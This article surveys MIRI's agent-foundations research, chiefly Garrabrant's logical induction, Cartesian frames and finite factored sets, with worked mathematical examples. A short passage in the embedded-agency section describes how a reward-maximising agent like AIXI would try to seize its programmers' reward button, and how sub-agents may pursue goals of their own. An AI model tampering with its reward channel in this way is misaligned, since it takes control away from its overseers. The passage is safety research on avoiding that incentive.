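# Scott Garrabrant's frameworks and MIRI's agent-foundations research, 2016 to 2024

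## Reasoning from inside the world: MIRI's problem and logical induction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than humans. Starting in the mid-2010s, a small group of its researchers looked for a mathematical theory of what agents, beliefs and goals are, as groundwork for making such AI safe. MIRI calls this research agent foundations, and it parted with the group in 2024. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant led or contributed to three of the group's main public results: logical induction (2016), Cartesian frames (2020) and finite factored sets (2021).

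The questions come from MIRI's first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, how to specify good goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers improve its design, since early designs will contain mistakes. Most of the problems researchers could already work on concerned reliability.

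MIRI's researchers did not think testing alone was enough. They cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a search program had to evolve a circuit that oscillates. The program turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation limited to the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution, so researchers could not have used it to predict the result.

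Soares and Fallenstein took their model of what theory could add from computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how an ideal player could search the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can build the whole tree, but explaining why practical chess programs work requires the idea of it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for general intelligence. They granted that practice often comes before theory, but argued that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people.

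### Deconfusion

Most of what the programme produced has no direct engineering use, and MIRI did not expect it to have any. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained in a 2018 strategy update that such research produces "deconfusion", the ability to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, he could think about infinity clearly because he had learned the coherent concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out since then.

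Soares suspected that "optimization", and "aiming" an AI at a task, were still as poorly understood as infinity was around 1700. People could build a very capable AI anyway. Evolution produced human intelligence without any concepts, but humans use birth control even though evolution selected them for reproduction. Soares feared that developers would likewise build a powerful system by trial and error before anyone could say precisely what it was trying to do.

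Outsiders have trouble applying this standard. Soares conceded that, for the time being, judging whether a result reduced confusion depended mostly on abstract argument, with little support from demonstrations. He quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who wrote that without the concept of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

### An agent inside its environment

The largest of these confusions is about the agent's place in the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, introduce it with Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. His mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game.

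AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, is a mathematically precise version of Alexei. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far. It weights each program for such an environment by 2 to the power of minus the program's length, so simpler ones count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in all computable environments. But AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

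Demski and Garrabrant use a robot called Emmy as an example of an embedded agent. She is part of the environment she is trying to change, smaller than it, and made of the same stuff, with no fixed boundary between the two. They sort the problems this creates into four areas.

In decision theory, an agent normally chooses the action with the best outcome, which presupposes a function from actions to outcomes. Emmy has no such function. She will take one action, and if she knows her own source code, she may be able to prove which one. The "five-and-ten problem" shows how this can lead to a bad choice. A program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is to get the most money. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise it takes the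 10.

Given enough time to search, this program takes the 5. This follows from Löb's theorem: if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then one can prove P. Let P be "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". A proof of P would lead the program to take the 5. It would then get 5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because the program would not take the 10, and in logic an if-statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The program can prove this, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof, and the program finds it.

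A little uncertainty about its own behaviour does not reliably help an agent. The agent might always turn left because it believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would expect other disasters too. The uncertainty makes its probabilities well defined, but it still avoids the right-hand path for a bad reason.

A complete model of Emmy's world would have to include Emmy, so it would be as big as she is and could not fit inside her head. Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of learning, starts from a list of possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. If the true world is not on the list, the probabilities may oscillate forever.

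Robust delegation is the problem of handing one's goals to something more capable, whether a new machine or one's own future self. Suppose AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever it does something they like. Controlling the button earns more reward than pleasing the programmers, so a clever enough AIXI will try to take it. Daniel Dewey proposed removing this incentive by having the agent judge each plan by its present standard of value. A plan to tamper with that standard would then score low, though somebody would still have to specify the standard.

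Subsystem alignment concerns conflict inside the agent. A machine that builds houses may delegate part of the job to a sub-agent whose only goal is to build stairs, and the sub-agent may then pursue that goal even when doing so makes the house worse. Such a conflict can also arise unintentionally, when a search through a large space of programs finds one with its own goals.

Demski and Garrabrant regard these as aspects of one problem. They worry that the usual concepts of agency fail even in a case as simple as the $5 bill, and that people who build powerful systems with those concepts will be in a bad position, though they do not predict that a future AI will run into trouble over a $5 bill. They leave aside the long argument over whether AI developers need such insights at all.

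### Uncertainty about what follows

Logical induction, which predates this survey, deals with part of the world-model problem. An agent too small to work out every consequence of its beliefs will be unsure of things that already follow from what it knows, which is called logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of a computer running a known program. One might be unsure of the output because the input depends on an unseen coin toss, and looking at the coin would settle the matter. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, only more thinking will help.

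Under ordinary probability theory, a reasoner cannot be uncertain about a mathematical truth. One of the theory's laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. A mathematical truth follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". A reasoner who obeys the law must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

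The usual defence of the probability laws has the same difficulty. The defence is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the customer does not can also construct a Dutch book, so only a reasoner who knows every consequence of its beliefs is safe.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why it doesn't work for a computer to start with rough probabilities and update them on each new theorem. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a theory as rich as arithmetic. The computer therefore starts with no correct hypothesis, and its probabilities oscillate wildly instead of settling as the theorems come in.

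### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the idea of betting but weakened the requirement, so that their reasoner only has to avoid being exploited by opponents with limited computing time.

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market that sells shares in the sentences of a formal language. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on day n means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75% that day, and the reasoner must buy and sell at the prices it posts. A slow deductive process runs alongside the market and publishes a growing list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

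A trader is a program that places orders based on the date and the history of prices. It counts as efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day n is bounded by a polynomial in n. Its orders must also change smoothly as prices change, because otherwise a relative of the liar paradox could leave the market with no price at which the trader stops trading. The sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" is true and worth buying when its price is below 50 cents, but false and worth selling at 50 cents or more. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price, while one whose orders change smoothly must pass through some price at which it orders nothing.

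To decide whether a trader has beaten the market, one values its cash and shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all such assignments, are bounded below but not above, meaning that it risks a limited sum while its possible gains grow without limit. It can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose that arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has spent $5. Once "A or B" is published, its shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment.

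The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor.

The digits of pi illustrate how this forces prices to be sensible. Suppose a share in "the nth digit of pi is a 7" costs 5 cents for every n. A trader buys one share, waits until the deductive process has settled that digit, and then buys a share in a later one. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, a thousand rounds cost $50 and pay about $100. The trader makes 5 cents a round on average and can keep repeating the trade forever.

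Waiting limits the trader's risk. If it bought a new share every day, unsettled shares could pile up, and its losses would be unbounded under the assignment that makes them all false. Because it waits, it never has more than 5 cents at risk in unsettled shares. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep the price at 5 cents, or at any level that stays clearly below 10. A similar trader that sells instead of buying rules out prices that stay clearly above 10, so the price of the nth share on day n has to approach 10 cents.

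This last step assumes that no efficient trader can predict the digits, but once n is large, a program has time to compute the nth digit by day n and could do better than guess. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore state the careful version for positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows too quickly for an efficient trader to compute the digits in time. Even there, the price of 10 cents is temporary, because the price of a digit's share moves towards $1 or zero once the deductive process settles that digit.

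### How to build one

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by describing a program that computes one. The construction starts with a single trader and looks for prices at which that trader cannot profit. It uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, while keeping every price between zero and $1. Because the trader's orders change continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot make money. The program uses brute-force search to approximate these prices closely enough that the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, and no more than $1 over all days.

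The program then merges all efficient traders into one. It lists them and runs each with a budget of $1, of $2, of $3 and so on, scaling down any order that could overrun the budget. The copy of trader number k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), and the combined trader places the weighted sum of all the orders. One more trader joins each day, which keeps the calculation finite. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, because it would collect a fixed fraction of that trader's gains while all the other copies together could lose at most $2. But the program sets each day's prices so that the combined trader can never gain more than $1. Therefore, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

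### Properties and limits

The program needs only to be computable and to withstand efficient traders. Many other properties follow, often because some trader could make money if the prices lacked them.

If a price swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, for example, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. So every price settles, and the settled prices are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. The price of every theorem approaches $1, and the price of every refutable sentence approaches zero. Abram Demski had already published an algorithm in 2012 that was coherent in the limit. The advance is in how the prices behave before the proofs arrive. If any efficient procedure writes out a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the deductive process won't reach its proof until far later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare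 this to G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims that he begins to trust the rest.

Logical inductors are also well calibrated. Among the sentences that an inductor prices at about 80 cents, the proportion that are true converges to about 80%, if it converges at all. If truths and falsehoods come in ever longer, unpredictable runs, the proportion is only guaranteed to keep returning to about 80%, and it may be far off in between.

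Some sentences are about the market's own prices. The price of "my price on day n is below 80 cents" converges to 80 cents, so closely that efficient traders cannot tell which side it will fall on. Logical inductors also have a property called self-trust. Roughly, a logical inductor assigns a sentence a probability of at least about 95%, conditional on its later assigning that sentence a probability above 95%. Gödel and others showed that formal proof systems cannot have strong forms of self-trust. The self-trust result for logical inductors is relevant to robust delegation, where an agent has to rely on a later and more capable version of itself.

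All these guarantees concern the long run, and the criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. A logical inductor with every price set to zero on day 23 is still a logical inductor. There is also no general computable bound on how long the prices of theorems take to come close to $1, because such a bound would give a method for deciding which sentences have proofs, and no such method exists. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their program wastes resources and is "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

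Logical induction does better as deconfusion. Soares claimed only that logical inductors offer a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics, and the paper supports that claim. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that they and earlier writers had wanted in such a reasoner, and their program has twelve of them, all of which follow from one criterion. It lacks efficiency, and it does not grow certain of a general statement as it sees more and more instances, which no computable reasoner with coherent limiting beliefs can do. Garrabrant and colleagues leave it unclear whether a logical inductor gives sensible answers about what would follow from something false, as the program in the five-and-ten problem needed to do.

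The program also makes no decisions, not even about which questions to spend time on. It receives theorems from a deductive process that its prices cannot influence, so the set-up already separates the reasoner from everything else. Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who tries out different agents on a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with a hole for it, "which is most of the work". Logical induction provides no way to determine where an agent begins and ends or what it can affect, and Garrabrant took up those questions in Cartesian frames.

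## Cartesian frames: drawing the line between agent and environment

AIXI and similar models begin with a fixed boundary between agent and environment. In October 2020 Garrabrant began a series of twelve posts that keep the boundary but treat it as a choice about how to describe the world. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines a Cartesian frame as a set of options for an agent, a set of options for its environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair of options.

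A small frame can be written as a matrix. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the environment's, and each entry is the resulting world. The matrix looks like the payoff table of a two-player game, with worlds in place of payoffs.

The same set of worlds can have many frames. In a frame for a football team, the rows are the whole team's possible actions. In a frame for one player, the columns include the teammates' choices as well as the rival team's. Neither frame is the true one. Garrabrant wanted to derive inputs, outputs and time from the matrix, hoping they would then depend less on exactly where one draws the line between agent and environment.

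### Control and observation

Garrabrant's main example is an agent that may carry an umbrella on a day that may be rainy or sunny.

| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Umbrella only if rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Umbrella only if sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

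Suppose for now that the agent has only the top two rows. An event is a set of worlds, such as the two worlds with an umbrella in them. The agent can ensure an event if some row lies entirely inside it, and can prevent the event if some row lies entirely outside it. The agent controls an event if it can both ensure and prevent it. This agent controls whether it carries an umbrella but not whether it rains, because each of its rows contains one rainy world and one sunny one.

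Observation is the ability to make one's choice depend on something. An agent observes an event S if, for any two rows a and b, it also has a row c for the policy "a if S, otherwise b". In each column, c's entry matches a's if c's entry is in S, and b's otherwise.

The agent with two rows does not observe rain, since it has no row for "umbrella if it rains, otherwise no umbrella". The agent with all four rows does, because for any two rows, it has a row that matches the first if it rains and the second if it is sunny. It can also now control whether its umbrella matches the weather.

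This definition does not include a sensor, and the matrix does not mark any option as more basic than another. "Umbrella only if rain" can be treated as a policy built from two simple actions, but one could equally start with "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather" and build "always carry an umbrella" from those.

The definitions give strange results when the agent might not exist. Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is born, so every row has the same entry there. Because every row now contains the meteor world, no event can include all of one row and none of another, so the agent controls nothing. It can still ensure that it carries an umbrella if there is no meteor. It also counts as observing whether the meteor hits, since its options make no difference in that column and any policy that depends on the meteor is trivially available.

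### Why control excludes observation

If the environment has at least one option, no agent both controls and observes the same event. Suppose an agent did both for the event of carrying an umbrella. Because it controls the event, it has one row with an umbrella in every column and another with no umbrella in any column. Because it observes the event, it must also have a row for the policy "if I am carrying an umbrella, do what the no-umbrella row does, and otherwise do what the umbrella row does". If this row's entry in some column had an umbrella, it would have to match the no-umbrella row's entry, and if it had no umbrella, it would have to match the umbrella row's entry. Both are impossible, so no such row exists. The same argument works for every event.

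It follows that the column alone must settle any event the agent observes. But that isn't enough to make an event observable. In the frame with two rows, the column settles the weather, yet the agent cannot observe it. Garrabrant (2020) sharpened the theorem in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* by showing that its only exceptions are frames with at least one row and no columns, in which every event counts as both controlled and observed. The theorem also has a one-sided version, which says that if an agent can both ensure and observe an event, the event is inevitable, meaning that it contains every world in the matrix.

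At the extremes the result sounds wrong. A bystander with a single row and a column for each of the four worlds observes everything and controls nothing. An agent with four rows and a single column controls every event that is neither certain nor impossible, but observes none of them. Garrabrant's answer is that in a theory about choices, the closest thing to an input is whatever an agent can condition its choices on. So "observe" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, where people can also observe things they control, such as whether they are carrying an umbrella.

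### Maps between frames

The theory compares frames by means of maps, or morphisms. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a map from frame C to frame D as a pair of functions that run in opposite directions. The function g turns each option of C's agent into an option of D's agent, and h turns each option of D's environment into an option of C's environment. For every agent option a in C and every environment option f in D, the pair must satisfy

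a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f,

where · and ⋆ are the functions that give the resulting worlds in C and D. Both routes have to lead to the same world.

In a talk also titled *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) interprets such a map as an interface that lets C's agent play against D's environment. If a map exists, D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can. The two-row umbrella frame maps into the four-row one by sending each row and column to itself. There is no map in the other direction, because only the four-row frame's agent can ensure that its umbrella matches the weather.

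Mathematicians already knew these matrices and maps as Chu spaces. Garrabrant gave them a new name because he interprets them as agents, which raises different mathematical questions.

Two frames count as equivalent if, after duplicate rows and columns are deleted, they differ only in their labels. Suppose the agent could also carry its umbrella while thinking of the colour green. If the worlds do not record thoughts, this option adds a duplicate row, so the new frame is equivalent to the original.

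Frames can also be combined. The talk builds the four-row umbrella frame from two agents, one certain of rain and one certain of sun, each with two options. The combined agent picks an option for each case, which gives 2 × 2 rows, and the environment determines which case arises. Garrabrant proved that an agent observes an event exactly when its frame is equivalent to a combination of this kind, with one part for worlds inside the event and one for worlds outside it.

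### Subagents

Game theory can describe two players facing each other, but it has trouble with an agent that is part of another agent. In Garrabrant's framework, if C and D are Cartesian frames, C's agent is a subagent of D's agent when C's agent is playing a game whose outcome is the choice D's agent makes. Garrabrant distinguishes two kinds of subagent in *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* (2020).

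An additive subagent has fewer options. If the agent with four rows commits to ignoring the weather, it loses the two conditional rows and becomes the agent with two rows. A multiplicative subagent is like a member of a team. Suppose one player chooses x, the teammates choose y, and the rest of the world determines z. The team's frame has a row for each pair (x, y) and a column for each z. The player's frame has a row for each x and a column for each pair (y, z).

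Every subagent relation breaks down into these two. Garrabrant imagines a group of children who choose between baseball and football. When the group commits to football, it becomes a team, and Alice the football player is a member of that team.

Two agents can be subagents of each other. Suppose Alice and Bob are a team that can have either cake or pie, and Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide. Alice is a subagent of the team because she is a member of it. But if she commits to not asking Bob, she is left with a choice between cake and pie, which is the same frame as the team's. So the team is also a subagent of Alice.

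The two relationships correspond to two of the problem areas in *Embedded Agency*: conflict inside an agent, which concerns members of a team, and delegation to a later self, which concerns an agent before and after a commitment. In early drafts of that survey, Garrabrant used the word "subagent" in the titles of both sections. Frames describe only an agent's options, though, so a frame for the sub-agent that builds stairs would show how it can affect the house, but not that it cares only about stairs.

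### Coarser descriptions

One can also keep the frame but describe its worlds in less detail, by replacing each entry with a coarser one. If an event can be stated at both levels of detail, an agent controls it either at both levels or at neither. Garrabrant showed in *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020) that the agent can still observe any such event that it could observe at the finer level, and may also be able to observe some that it couldn't.

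His example is an AI that must say whether a number is prime. It can work out the answer, which makes it hot, and then answer correctly or incorrectly. It can say "prime" or "not prime" without thinking and stay cool. Or it can waste energy, which also makes it hot, and give either answer regardless of the number.

If the description of the worlds includes heat, the AI does not observe whether the number is prime. Observing this would require a row that matches the row for answering "prime" without thinking when the number is prime, and the row for answering "not prime" without thinking when it isn't. Such a row would always give the correct answer without producing heat, and the AI has no such option because working out the answer produces heat. If heat is removed from the description, the row for working out the answer meets the requirement, and primality becomes observable.

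This is useful for a theory of embedded agents. An embedded agent's computation, unlike AIXI's, is a physical event, and whether the agent counts as having an input depends on whether the description includes that event.

### Time

The exclusion theorem suggests an order in time, because whatever an agent observes must in some sense come before whatever it controls. Garrabrant developed this idea with a game in which Yosef picks the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe picks the second and Yosef picks the third. Yosef's frame has eight rows, one for each combination of a first digit (0 or 1) and a rule for the third (pick 0, pick 1, copy Zoe's digit or reverse it). He does not observe Zoe's digit in this frame, because his first digit cannot depend on it.

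Garrabrant then moves the choice of the first digit into the environment. This leaves a multiplicative subagent, Yosef after his first move, which does observe Zoe's digit. Repeating this step for a longer process gives a series of frames in which the agent never gains control or loses observations.

The derivation is only partial, because to produce the series one has to supply the stages in order, by grouping the histories that agree up to each moment. The frames then show how control and observation change from one stage to the next, but one cannot derive the order from them. Garrabrant thought he had only begun to explore the subject.

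### What the framework takes for granted

Garrabrant limits the theory to what agents could do, not what they will or should do. It includes no probabilities, goals or account of how an agent learns. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild note that one would have to add probabilities over the columns to state that an agent maximises expected utility.

One reader of the original posts asked where the agent's freedom to choose comes from if prior causes determine everything. The theory does not explain this, because it assumes free choice among options. That assumption matters for the five-and-ten problem, where the difficulty was to work out what would happen if the agent took the other bill, because a frame already contains the world that results from every option. Garrabrant suggests that one can read the columns as the agent's uncertainty about how the world depends on its behaviour, but this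 represents the uncertainty without giving the agent a way to resolve it.

Another reader doubted that the worlds could be complete physical states. In an interesting frame, different pairs of choices sometimes lead to the same world, but the microscopic laws of physics do not merge distinct states. The worlds would then have to be a simplified model made to suit one agent, and it is unclear why other agents' frames should use the same model. The reader guessed that subagents were the reason. Subagents do provide a reason, since a player's frame and a team's frame can be compared only if both use the same worlds.

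Cartesian frames also do not fit with logical induction. A frame assumes a set of possible worlds, including ones that never come about, but a reasoner who is unsure of a digit of pi has to consider cases that are impossible. Garrabrant called the connection to logical uncertainty a major open problem.

### Reception and later use

Ramana Kumar made the most concrete correction. Garrabrant had claimed that an agent who can choose which of two games to play controls only the events it controls in one game or the other. Kumar gave a counterexample with two outcomes, x and y. The agent can force x but not y in one game, and y but not x in the other. In either game alone it controls nothing, because it can't both force and prevent the same outcome, but it can control the outcome by choosing the game. Garrabrant replied, "This is the danger of 'Trivial' proofs," and deleted the claim.

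Kumar also worked on a formalisation in higher-order logic, a language in which a computer can check proofs and catch this kind of slip. The collection of all frames was too large for his system to represent, which raised the question of whether finite frames would be enough. Garrabrant thought little would be lost by restricting to them, as he had mostly been imagining finite cases.

The 2021 paper is a shorter version that Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild rewrote for philosophers. It presents frames as a theory of the acts that decision theory usually takes as given. One proposed use is for Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds, the question of what guarantees that the best act in a simplified description is still the best in a more detailed one. Another is for the question of whether rational individuals can form an irrational group. Frames give the group options of its own, so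 one could apply the same standard of rationality to the group and its members. Garrabrant and colleagues do not work out either application, and the usual standard, maximising expected utility, requires probabilities, which the framework lacks.

Ben Pace reviewed the introduction for a retrospective on 2020 by the forum LessWrong. He valued it for philosophical reasons, writing that it made precise the idea of having more or less agency, in terms of which facts one can force to be true, though he had not understood the mathematics on his first few readings. Later forum posts that link to the introduction include a 2021 post that treats Cartesian frames as a case of another formalism, generalised models, and a 2022 series on boundaries as a concept missing from utility theory.

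Links are weak evidence of use. Garrabrant had hoped that a decent-sized group of researchers would use Cartesian frames as readily as the standard model, in which an agent exchanges actions and observations with its environment. He closed the series in November 2020 by asking others to take the work further, and expected to write no more about frames for a while. In his next framework, finite factored sets, he returned to the question of time and tried to infer the order of events instead of assuming it.

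## Finite factored sets: inferring time from independence

A correlation between two things does not show which caused the other, but patterns of correlation among three or more sometimes do. Suppose rain and a sprinkler on a timer are independent, and wet grass is correlated with both. Then wet grass does not cause rain, because if it did, the sprinkler would affect the rain through the grass, and the two would be correlated. The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. It starts from a list of variables and their joint probabilities and infers a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop.

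Garrabrant wanted to do without the list of variables. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons from the wrong variables. In the comments under *Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021), the transcript of a talk on the same work, he discussed a stock example about smoking, tar and cancer. One could replace tar and cancer with the total amount of "bad stuff" in the body and the ratio of tar to cancer. Pearl's conclusions depend on which pair one uses, and one cannot tell from observation which pair is right.

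Pearl's method cannot infer an order from observation alone among variables that are exact functions of one another. Applying it to every variable that anyone could define would mean including many such variables, so Garrabrant replaced the graph with a different structure.

### Factors and histories

Garrabrant starts with a set of possible worlds that has no other structure. A partition divides the set into non-overlapping classes and represents a variable, with one class for each value. For example, the set might contain four worlds, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Three partitions split these worlds into equal halves: by the first bit (X), by the second bit (Y), and by whether the two bits differ (V).

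A factorization is a set of partitions, called factors, each with more than one class, such that choosing one class from each factor always picks out exactly one world. X and Y form a factorization because the two bits together identify a world. X and V also form one, as do Y and V, because a world can be identified from either bit and whether the two bits differ. The fourth and last factorization has a single factor, which puts every world in its own class. A factored set is a set together with one of its factorizations.

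The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines which class a world falls in. With X and V as the factors, the history of X is just X, but the history of Y contains both factors, because the second bit depends on both. Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. One partition is before another if its history lies inside the other's, and strictly before if the other's history is larger. Here X and V are orthogonal, and both are strictly before Y. With Y and V as the factors, Y would be before X instead.

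Garrabrant's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step by a fixed rule. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. If the factors are the cells of the starting board, the history of any later cell is the patch of starting cells that can affect it. That patch has nine cells after one step and grows with each step. Garrabrant compares histories to past light cones in physics, the regions from which a signal could have reached a given event.

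### The fundamental theorem

Conditional orthogonality needs more care, because learning a fact can make independent factors dependent. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that recasts the theory, illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. Anyone who learns that the tosses matched can infer either one from the other, so the history of the first toss, given that they matched, contains both tosses.

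The history of X given an event E is the smallest set of factors that meets two conditions. First, the factors must determine X within E. Second, E must not link them to the remaining factors, meaning that combining their values from one world in E with the remaining factors' values from another world in E always gives a world in E. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for every value of Z, their histories given that value share no factor.

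The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects this definition to probability. It concerns product distributions, which make the factors independent, so that a world's probability is the product of the probabilities of its factor values. X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when every product distribution satisfies

P(x and z) · P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) · P(z)

for all values x, y and z. This equation is the usual definition of independence given Z.

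One direction is unsurprising because variables that depend on separate independent factors are independent. For the other, Garrabrant writes the probability of each event as a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors' values. If the equation holds in every product distribution, its two sides must be the same polynomial. Polynomials, like whole numbers, split into irreducible parts in only one way, and he uses this to show that the histories of X and Y given Z cannot overlap. Pearl's theory has a matching theorem for d-separation, a test for finding independences from the arrows of a graph.

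### Two bits with numbers

If two variables are correlated and nothing else is known, Pearl's method can't determine whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both. Garrabrant showed that two bits can be enough to infer which comes first, because his method also considers variables computed from them, such as whether the bits are equal.

Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.3. Y copies X, but with probability 0.1 an error flips the copy, so V is 1 when there is an error. In the last column of the table, X is a fair coin instead.

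| X | Y | V | Probability if X is 1 with probability 0.3 | Probability if X is a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

In the first case, X is independent of V because both are 1 with probability 0.03, which is 0.3 × 0.1. Y is not independent of V. Y is 1 with probability 0.34, so independence would require Y and V to both be 1 with probability 0.034, but the actual probability is 0.07.

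Now assume that X and V are independent because they are orthogonal. Anyone who knows Y and V can work out X, so every factor in X's history is in Y's history or in V's. None is in V's, so X's history lies inside Y's. Anyone who knows X and Y can work out V, so by the same argument V's history lies inside Y's. V varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history but not in X's, so X is strictly before Y.

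Garrabrant's argument allows the factored set to have more worlds than the four observed, with a function that maps each of its worlds to an observable one. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin, then rolls a six-sided die on heads or a ten-sided die on tails. There are 16 observable outcomes, but the model has 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 worlds, because each world also specifies what the other die would have shown. Garrabrant infers that X is before Y only if X is before Y in every model that fits the observed independences.

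A longer proof orders three bits in time. Suppose that X is independent of V, as before, and that a third bit, Z, is correlated with both. If Z is independent of each of them once Y is known, and Y does not fully determine Z, then X is before Y and Y is before Z.

### When the numbers coincide

The method fails when X is a fair coin. Y and V are then both 1 with probability 0.05, which is 0.5 × 0.1, so Y is independent of V as well. If both independences came from orthogonality, V's history would share no factor with X's or Y's. But X and Y together determine V, so V's history would be empty and V could not vary. Since V does vary, no factored set fits all the independences.

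Let X be 1 with probability p, and let errors have probability q, strictly between 0 and 1. X and V are independent for any such p and q. Y and V are both 1 with probability (1 − p)q, while Y is 1 with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Y and V are independent only if the first quantity equals q times the second, which requires p to be one half. The method has to assume that independence in the data comes from structure and not from such a coincidence. Pearl's method needs a similar assumption.

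The commenter cousin_it showed how easily the coincidence can arise. Let X be whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether the person is older than the median. Both have probability one half, so each is independent of whether X and Y differ, however height and age are related. Garrabrant replied that one should avoid probabilities of exactly one half in this framework unless there is a specific reason to use them. He suggested treating symmetry as a second source of independence, which would need a more complicated theory.

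The method can also miss an order that exists. In the example, errors are equally likely whether X is 0 or 1. If Y miscopied ones more often than zeros, X would be correlated with V and the argument would not apply. Cousin_it gave the example of whether someone has a car on Monday and on Tuesday, where people without cars may be more likely to get one than owners are to lose theirs. Garrabrant agreed that the independence implies the order, but not the reverse.

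Other researchers had already found ways to infer the direction of causation between two variables. One commenter pointed to a technique for numerical data that predicts Y from X and checks whether the errors are independent of X. Garrabrant and colleagues cite an earlier method that uses the independence of functions of variables but covers only two binary variables. Factored sets are more general because they treat every function of the variables the same way.

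### Is the order really time?

The same mathematics applies where nothing happens in sequence. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. In terms borrowed from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, the symbol is "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" otherwise. Barring coincidences in the probabilities, colour is then classed as before grueness. Garrabrant welcomed this result because it gives a formal sense in which colour is a more basic concept than grueness, but "before" here means something closer to "depends on less" than to "happens earlier".

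Cousin_it pressed this point with an example in which Bob looks into ten envelopes and then tells Alice what is in three of them. Her knowledge depends on three factors, and his depends on those three and seven more, so hers counts as strictly before his, even though she got it from him.

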